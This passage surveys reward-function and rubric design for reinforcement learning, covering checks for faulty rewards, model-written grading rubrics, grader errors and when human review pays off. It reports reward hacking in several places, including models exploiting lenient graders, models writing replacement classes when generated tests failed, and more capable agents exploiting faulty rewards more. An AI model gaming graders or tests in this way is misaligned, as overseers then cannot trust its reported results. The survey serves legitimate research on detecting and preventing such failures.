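Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for common faults in a reward function, and most of the checks need no training run. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning. They also reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of them in detail.

| Check | Result for the driving rewards |
|---|---|
| Is there shaping without a guarantee that it is safe? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
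| Does the function rank trajectories as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a better racing line |
| Is an important outcome missing? | Example: passenger comfort |
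| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Example: separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the published description complete? | Yes, in 1 of 10 |

The second check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every 100 metres and loses 20 for a crash. If it crashes after 5 kilometres, it has 30 points, while a parked car has none.

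People wrote these functions by trial and error, which systems like *Eureka* automate. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning. They suspect that designers usually train for longer after choosing the final function, which gives the agent more time to find a fault that didn't show up in the shorter runs.

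## Can a language model write the grading rules used to train other language models?

Language models already write grading rules for tens of thousands of questions at a time, and models trained on those rules improve. In one comparison, model-written rules based on a good reference answer worked about as well as rules written by physicians, while those written without a reference answer were usually somewhat worse. As with robots, the recurring problem is that models learn to exploit whatever the rules fail to penalise.

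*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model fits the usual reinforcement learning setup. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

A program can grade arithmetic by comparing the answer with the correct one, and code by running tests. Neither method works for a question about treating a patient, so researchers use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second language model, the grader, applies to each answer.

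### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions:

1. **Input.** GPT-4o receives a question and a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's judgement.
2. **Criteria.** GPT-4o writes a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).
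3. **Weights.** The researchers convert the labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
4. **Answers.** Qwen writes 16 answers to each question.
5. **Grading.** GPT-4o-mini decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
6. **Reward.** A program adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight.
7. **Training.** The algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

As a formula, with w for a criterion's weight and c equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the reward is

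r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

One published question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) in total, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies four of the published criteria to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 and briefly explains why. Answer B works through the formula and mentions that doctors usually start with a partial dose, but then recommends all 780 at once.

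| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that the test result indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 |

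The dangerous answer, B, scores higher. If the rubric also had a pitfall criterion, "avoids recommending the full amount at once", with a weight of 0.9, answer A would score 2.6 / 3.9, or 0.67, and answer B would score 2.0 / 3.9, or 0.51.

Pitfalls are also easy to score backwards. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, so that an answer earns points for avoiding the mistake. But in their printed prompt, they instruct the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". If a pitfall kept the wording "Does not mention the risks" and had a positive weight, an answer would earn points for omitting the risks.

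In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This version had the best results overall, possibly because it does not depend on fixed weights, but its marks are harder to explain.

### With and without an expert

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians had already written rubrics. They trained on 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others, using the single-mark version for all the rubrics:

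| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric and no reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, but no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric by a model alone | 32.0% |
| A rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two are effectively equal. The result for a model alone depends on which model writes the rubrics. In a similar experiment, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2 percent, nearly the same as the score from the physicians' rubrics.

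Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had physicians correct a model's drafts. GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, one physician proposed changes, and a second checked them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on each set:

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | Safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 85.3 |
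| Physicians' revisions | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.1, using physicians' general principles | 51.1 | 80.7 |

The physicians' revisions raised the HealthBench score by 4 points but lowered the score on the safety test, from a different benchmark, by almost 4. The drafts also drew partly on physicians' judgment, because GPT-5.1's input included two answers to each question and showed which one most of three physicians preferred.

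The physicians' work took 632 hours and cost about $15,000, or $2.16 per question. The method in the last row of the table may spread that cost over more questions. Lyu and colleagues condensed the revised rubrics into 119 general principles, such as how to advise someone who may need urgent care, and GPT-5.1 turned the relevant ones into a rubric for each question. This worked as well as revising every rubric, though the principles came from the same questions. Adding 16,872 new questions raised the HealthBench score to 52.9.

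The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is much larger when the task is to choose the better of two answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 57.3 percent of the time without a rubric, 60.4 percent with its own and 82.5 percent with a human-written one. Having models write more rubrics or revise them repeatedly did not close the gap. The researchers chose the pairs to mislead graders, so a mediocre rubric probably does less harm on an average training question.

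Reading a rubric may not reveal its weaknesses. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated generated rubrics for computer tasks 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for rubrics designed by experts. The generated rubrics sometimes missed unusual situations, such as a website that limits how many requests a program may send.

### Missing criteria and needless ones

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human ones. The methods recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria, while 54 to 76 percent of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Some of the unmatched criteria may be reasonable additions, but leaving out a human criterion can change which answer scores higher. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for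 asking for the rate, but the generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3 percent over one that asked for the rate.

This failure is common when the honest response is to say that the question has no answer. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a few documents that could not settle it. In one task, the user demanded a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no chance. Under this rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

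Across 150 such tasks, Claude Opus 5 tried to write an unsupported answer that scored at least as well as the honest one. It succeeded against 8 percent of its own rubrics, the lowest rate among eleven models, and 26 percent of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. Opus 5's lead is less certain because it both wrote the unsupported answers and checked the results. Adding safety advice to the rubric-writing prompt did not solve the problem.

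The measured failure rates also depend heavily on how the checker is set up. On 45 of the harder tasks, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, attacks and marks the same but changed the checker's setup, and the failure rate went from 33 to 76 percent.

One way to find missing criteria is to look at actual answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, add criteria for flaws it doesn't cover, and remove shallow criteria. The resulting scores agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9 percent better than the scores from the best competing method did.

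### Rewarding mention over correctness

It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from generated medical and science rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2 percent of the total weight. Criteria that check that statements are true or that something undesirable is absent made up only 8.6 percent. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

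Models trained on the generated rubrics wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. In the medical experiment with a strong grader, three leading models compared answers from before and after training. They chose the answers from after training on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the answers from before training on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

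Results from adding negative criteria as a remedy have been discouraging so far. In *RubricHub* (2026), training with only positive criteria produced a HealthBench score of 66.2, compared with 63.2 when the rubrics also included penalties. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference when they removed pitfall criteria, and suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. However, HealthBench mostly rewards answers for what they include, so it may not measure much of the harm that penalties prevent.

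Overlapping criteria make the imbalance worse. The full bicarbonate rubric has one criterion for applying the formula and another, labelled important, for showing the steps of the same calculation. If the table above included both, answer B would get 2.7 out of 3.7, or 0.73, and answer A would fall to 0.46. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. One version removes similar criteria together, because a remaining near-duplicate would keep rewarding the same behaviour. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best.

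### Checklists from instructions

Everyday requests may have no expert answer, but the instruction itself contains requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns 130,000 user instructions into lists of yes-or-no questions. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, receives answers of varying quality from smaller models, lists the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 instructions, the researchers preferred these checklists 56 percent of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38 percent.

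A grader scores each item from 0 to 100. If code can check a requirement exactly, such as using a letter at least three times, Qwen also writes a small program to check it, and the system averages the program's result with the grader's score. So an answer that fails an exact check can still get half the credit if the grader misses the failure.

Training on the checklists improved a smaller Qwen model on all five benchmarks. Its score on one test of following detailed instructions rose from 78.1 to 84.1. In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the researchers added to every checklist a requirement that the response directly address the request without unnecessary or off-topic material.

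### Test programs

Like a safety constraint, a generated test can be too loose and let faulty code pass, or too strict and reject correct code. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about 40 to 50 percent of the generated tests were usable at all. When a test failed, some models wrote new classes meant to replace the code under test.

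In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a model to write ten programs that generate test inputs for each programming problem. They get the expected outputs from human solutions rather than from the model, and keep a test only if the solutions agree on the output. This added 430,215 tests of correctness. When a solution fails a new test, the test may be invalid, the solution may have been wrongly labelled as correct, or the problem may be unsuitable, so the researchers also filter the solutions and the problems.

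Wrong solutions can be used to write better tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks. Two language models looked for faulty repairs that had passed the existing tests. When the models could demonstrate a fault, the researchers turned the demonstration into a new test, which produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. The models also made mistakes. Two of the researchers examined 15 repairs that the models had called faulty, and one agreed with them on 10 and the other on 12.

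### What an exploitable grader can cost

Even a good rubric fails if the grader applies it inaccurately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the grader had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

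The graders typically erred by giving full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement. In the bicarbonate example, a careless grader might accept "about 150 mEq" without the four-hour period. The graders also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. Both graders made a similar mix of these errors, but the weaker one made about seven times as many.

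With GPT-4o-mini as grader, this lowered the model's HealthBench score, which peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as grader, for both training and testing, so some of its gains may come from the grader's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide, without an outside grader, when to stop training. They show the trained model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would be if the model had not seen the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

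A stronger grader still has limits, because physicians often disagree with each other about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, where 1 is perfect. The average physician scored 0.65.

Training with faulty tests does not always produce a detectably worse model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit in which the tests for at least a quarter of the coding tasks examined accepted a wrong solution. The researchers trained one model with such tests and another with stricter ones. The models' pass rates on new problems differed by 0.20 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

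However, a pass rate measures only coding performance. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit faulty graders during training also began to misbehave in other ways.

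## When does a person need to check the specification?

A person needs to check a specification when a mistake could do lasting harm, or when no reliable measure would reveal the mistake. When simulations take little compute and have a reliable test of success, an automated search may find a good function sooner than a reviewer would. Reviewers can also make mistakes. When 30 people trained in reinforcement learning wrote reward functions for a very simple task, more than half of the functions failed to express the task.

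### How well do experts write rewards?

That result comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023). Participants came from four US research universities and had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Most were PhD students, though passing one in-depth course was enough to qualify.

The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. The agent gets hungry again unless it eats at every step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. They also chose the training algorithm and its settings.

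A correct reward function was easy to write, since it only had to give 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 percent of participants added shaping anyway. The correct policy scored highest under 83 percent of the submitted functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

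One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the worst layout, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent gets 2.7 points on the way there, about 10 from eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. The trip therefore averages roughly 0.13 per step (3.7 points in 28 steps), even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food. Staying at the water gives 0.3 in about nine steps out of ten and −1 in the tenth, or 0.17 per step.

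Most participants (83 percent) set rewards by judging how good each state was on its own, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Reward flooding also involves overlooking how rewards add up, so a person reviewing a generated function may well miss the flaw.

Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards too closely to one training setup. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their submission with one or more of three standard algorithms. One person discarded a function that produced 138,092 steps without hunger over a training run and submitted one that produced 1,031 with the same algorithm. This criterion for overfitting is fairly easy to meet, because a discarded function has to do much better with only one of the three algorithms.

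But a larger computer experiment supports the finding. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the results. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 had almost no relationship to the ranking with 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order). So a reviewer who approves a function after seeing it work has approved it only for the training settings used.

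The study shows that expert authorship is weak evidence that a reward is right. It covers one task and did not test language models, so it cannot show whether people or models write better rewards. The same paper includes the survey of 24 experts that *Eureka* cites on trial and error.

### What has human input changed?

People can still improve generated rewards a good deal, even with rough input. On every task tested, *Eureka*'s search did better when it started from a human-written reward than from scratch.

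In another experiment in the same paper, a person gave comments instead of code. The fitness score for a running humanoid was its forward speed, which doesn't measure how it runs. The researchers replaced the automatic training statistics with the person's comments in everyday language, and GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of 16. Twenty students from outside the project then watched videos of this robot and the best robot from the automated search, in random order. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments. It ran more steadily but slightly slower, so a search that ranked robots by speed would have rejected it. The experiment compared only one pair of robots, so it can't show how reliably comments improve a gait.

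Xie and colleagues tested comments on stacking one cube on another, a task that GPT-4 could not reliably solve in one attempt. Two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 percent when the original prompt included a worked example from another task. Without the example, the first functions were worse and the comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, and people who know less about rewards might give less useful ones.

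In the Gran Turismo study, a researcher's comments also prevented unfair driving far more reliably than comments from a language model. DrEureka's safety instruction was a lighter form of human input, and its effect was less certain.

Newer systems try to automate the commenting. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical failure that training statistics would miss, in which a four-legged robot told to trot pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the hind ones, earning a high reward for moving forward. In the paper's system, Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of each trained robot and describes what is wrong, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet revises the reward. The system keeps every earlier attempt, so it can return to one that partly worked.

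Human judges preferred the resulting behaviour to that of existing methods in 51 to 63 percent of comparisons, which ranges from almost no preference to a modest one. Video ratings may also miss large differences in performance. On the trotting task, a video model rated ROOT's robot 4.67 out of 5 and a robot trained with Yu and colleagues' template method 4.61. But on a simulator-based measure that combines staying upright, speed, foot contacts and smoothness, the two scored 86.8 and 9.8 percent, respectively.

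### What can a reviewer see?

Reading the code is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, which also used Hungry Thirsty, practitioners had to pick the better of two reward functions. Given only the functions, six of the 11 did no better than guessing, although three chose correctly every time. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

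Faults within a single line are easier to find by reading the specification. A careful reader can see that GPT-4's sepsis term ignores falling doses, or that *Eureka*'s penalty for spinning shrinks as the object speeds up. A missing line is harder to notice, which also limits E2CFD's manual review. An imbalance between terms shows up only when someone adds up the rewards over a whole episode.

Giving reviewers more numbers may not help unless someone summarises them. In the spacecraft study (2026), Muslimani and colleagues showed every participant 15 pairs of landings, an expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward that the current weights gave each landing. Participants without the alignment coefficient could have counted the disagreements themselves, but their agents landed on the pad much less often. Participants with the coefficient also reported 30 percent less workload, though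 they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

Watching the trained agent reveals things that reading the code does not, but it also misses things. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks in Assistax and 0.26 on the humanoid tasks.

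A low correlation can mean that the viewers missed something or that the score leaves something out. On Assistax, part of the problem was that viewers can't see force in a video. One robot earned a good score for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. On the humanoid tasks, the problem was the benchmark's own reward. Nine learned policies earned at least 75 percent of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then earned similar rewards with scripted robots that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place.

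The two raters agreed less about whether a robot moved naturally (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether it had finished the task (0.83). A single reviewer's idea of the intended behaviour may therefore differ from the user's. Still, human inspection revealed that some camera angles hid the outcome and some task descriptions were wrong, problems the automated judge had missed.

### Asking for rules instead of weights

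People seem to find it easier to say which rules are absolute than to give each rule a number. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in everyday planning rather than reinforcement learning. Users planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner with GPT-4 and marked each requirement as hard, meaning the plan must never break it, or soft, meaning a preference. An earlier version had a strictness slider, but users struggled to choose a value and to understand what the slider did. In a reinforcement learning specification, a hard rule would be a cost with a budget of zero, and a soft rule would be a term in the reward.

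U-Define converts each hard rule into temporal logic so that software can check the plan against it. It then translates the formula back into plain English for the user to approve. This step is valuable because the first translation can lose part of a rule. In a test on 36 rules, four formulas left out a logical connection. For example, one rule required the cook to get a snack during the cooking, but its formula only required the cook to get one at some point. A user would probably spot the difference in English if the translation back is accurate.

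Twelve everyday users found the full system more useful and satisfying than a version with only hard rules or no constraints, but not significantly more than a version with only soft rules. Half of them said they were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or failed to notice a violation, and they considered even a single miss unacceptable. Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, relied mainly on hard rules, such as budgets, deadlines and regulations.

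These studies are small, and a wedding plan is much easier to inspect than a policy, but they suggest asking a domain expert which limits are absolute and reading each one back in plain language. A doctor can identify those limits without knowing how a cost function works, but would need to understand the training algorithm to decide whether a term should weigh 0.3 or 0.5.

### When is a review worth the cost?

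A review is worth paying for if

p × d × L > c

A review pays for itself when pdL > c, where p is the chance that the specification contains a serious error that automated tests would miss, d is the chance that the reviewer finds it, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $400, one specification in 20 contains such an error, and the reviewer finds half of them. The review then pays for itself if the error would cost more than 400 / (0.05 × 0.5), or $16,000. An error that injures a patient usually costs far more than that, which justifies the review, but one that only wastes a simulation run usually costs far less.

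Without an independent measure of success, p is high, because a policy can do badly without anyone finding out. In sepsis treatment, for example, researchers can only estimate a policy's value from old records. Rare states also raise p. A training run may never include a child in the kitchen, but a person can think of one and ask how the function would score that situation.

Irreversible harm raises L and also rules out the usual remedy, which is to refine the specification after failed attempts. That is fine when the failure is a simulated robot falling, but it can't prevent an injury caused by the first failure.

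Some thresholds depend on the individual. A blood pressure that is normal for one patient may be too low for someone whose pressure is usually high, so a limit that is right on average can be wrong for a particular patient. Checking the function once, before training, does not solve this. Either the function has to take the patient's usual pressure as an input, or a clinician has to be able to override the limit.

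Terms and numbers that the model added without being asked are worth checking because they may be wrong and are easy to find. A reviewer can compare the code with the prompt and mark everything that the prompt does not explain. In the formula, both p and d are high for these additions. GPT-4's change-rate penalty for sepsis would be a good place to start.

A reviewer should also recheck a reward function when a stronger agent trains on it, even if a weaker agent behaved well. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning more of the written reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed suddenly once the agent passed a certain level of capability.

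### The case for leaving it to search

A good argument for skipping the review is that experts often write bad rewards and often misjudge those of others, while a simulator can test hundreds of candidates without anyone's help. Search also improves the design procedure itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks, changing one design choice at a time. This small search produced two methods that ranked first and second overall on 21 tasks, and the ranking held without the four tasks used in the search. Many of the choices expected to help made no clear difference.

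The argument holds when the measure of success is right and a failure uses up only computing time. Simulated tasks in which an arm opens drawers or presses buttons meet both conditions, because people's ratings agreed well with the score and a bad policy hurts nobody. Reading every candidate function for such a task is probably a waste of the reviewer's time.

A search guided by the benchmark score would keep the robot policy that scratched the patient's arm, and a better search would find more policies like it. The same researchers expect stronger methods to widen the gap between high scores and intended behaviour unless the score or the feedback covers how the robot does the task.

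Even where search works, someone has to check the fitness score that guides it. This takes much less work than reviewing the rewards, since a search may produce 400 candidate functions but uses one fitness score. For a simulated robot, looking for ways a policy could score well while doing the wrong thing is probably a better use of an hour than reading generated code.

### How to check a specification

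The six checks below are based on errors found in separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested them as a set. The easiest checks come first, and only the last requires a training run.

1. Check the units and signs. Work out each term by hand for one clearly good state and one clearly bad one. Suppose a cost function limits changes in dose to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the hospital records give micrograms per minute. For an 80-kilogram patient the limit should be 60, so the function would charge for almost every adjustment.

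2. Find the source of each threshold. List every number in the code and note whether it came from the prompt, a published guideline, data or the model. A domain expert should look first at those from the model, and should ask of every number whether it suits all the people or machines it will apply to. The prompt can be wrong too, as with a cup that spills at 12 degrees rather than 20.

3. Try each change in both directions. Raise the dose by 1 and then lower it by 1. If the two costs differ, as they do in GPT-4's sepsis term, there should be a medical reason. For a reward, move the agent towards the goal and back again. If the round trip earns points, the agent can repeat it, as the bicycle rider did.

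4. Count false alarms on expert data. Run the cost function over records of competent people at work and compare the total with the budget. A budget of zero for abrupt dose changes would rule out what doctors occasionally do. Someone with domain knowledge should read a sample of the alarms, because the function may be wrong or the expert may have made a mistake. A low count does not show that the function detects danger, since experts mostly avoid it, so the test also needs examples of known violations.

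5. Try extreme inputs. Plot each term over the full range of values that the simulator allows, and include missing readings. This would expose the lane-keeping function that treats a car 12 metres off course as perfectly safe. Then add up the total reward for extreme behaviour, such as standing still, repeating one bonus or ending the episode at once. The same sum would have exposed the reward for drinking forever.

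6. Watch the trained policy, and record what video cannot show, such as force and speed. Use several training runs and some layouts that played no part in the design, and include at least one measure that the reward function does not contain.

Software can help choose the layouts. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that looks for environments where the current reward may lead to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer. In tests with simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing those that looked hardest. In one revealing scene, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A reviewer picking test cases by eye would probably have skipped that scene as too easy.

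The reviewer needs the full problem description as well as the code. Knox and colleagues include in that description the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step, any of which can change which policy is best. It makes sense to repeat the earlier checks after each correction, because a reviewer's change can also cause harm. For instance, physicians' revisions to generated rubrics raised the main health score but lowered the score on a safety test.

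### Treating the written reward as evidence

A checked function may still be wrong somewhere, so another approach is to make the agent less literal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers write a reward with certain training situations in mind. The reward is a good guide in those situations but may be a bad one elsewhere. They therefore treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and infer the true objective from it and the training environment together. In the form of Bayes' rule:

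P(true | written, training) ∝ P(written | true, training) × P(true)

The first factor on the right is the probability that a designer with a given true objective would have written this reward for this training environment. It is high if an agent following the written reward in that environment would also perform well under the true objective.

Suppose the cup robot trained in a dry kitchen with a reward that subtracts 1 point per metre and has no term for puddles. It now finds a puddle on the 5-metre direct route. A dry detour is 7 metres long.

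| Possible true objective | Through the puddle | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Puddles do not matter | −5 | −7 |
| Driving through a puddle costs 10 points | −15 | −7 |

Both objectives fit the written reward equally well because the training kitchen had no puddles. A robot that followed its reward literally would drive through the water. A cautious robot would go around, because the worst case is −7 on that route and −15 through the water. In experiments by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this kind of cautious planning helped reduce harmful side effects and the exploitation of faulty rewards.

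The Hungry Thirsty results are consistent with this, since many participants' rewards were right for the easier layouts and wrong for the harder ones. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on the idea and simplifies the designer's job by having people write a separate reward for each environment, so they don't need a single function that works in all of them. The method then combines these rewards into a range of possible true rewards.

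However, a cautious robot would make the same detour around a harmless new rug, and it might not move at all if every route crossed something unfamiliar. It could then ask a person, so the reviewer would spend time only on states that the designer had not considered. The method also cannot protect against a hazard that the robot's sensors do not register, such as a puddle that they cannot distinguish from dry floor.

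The inference assumes that the written reward leads to roughly the right behaviour in the training environment, as it would if a competent designer had tested it there. A reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt and nobody has tested gives the agent much weaker evidence about what the user wants.
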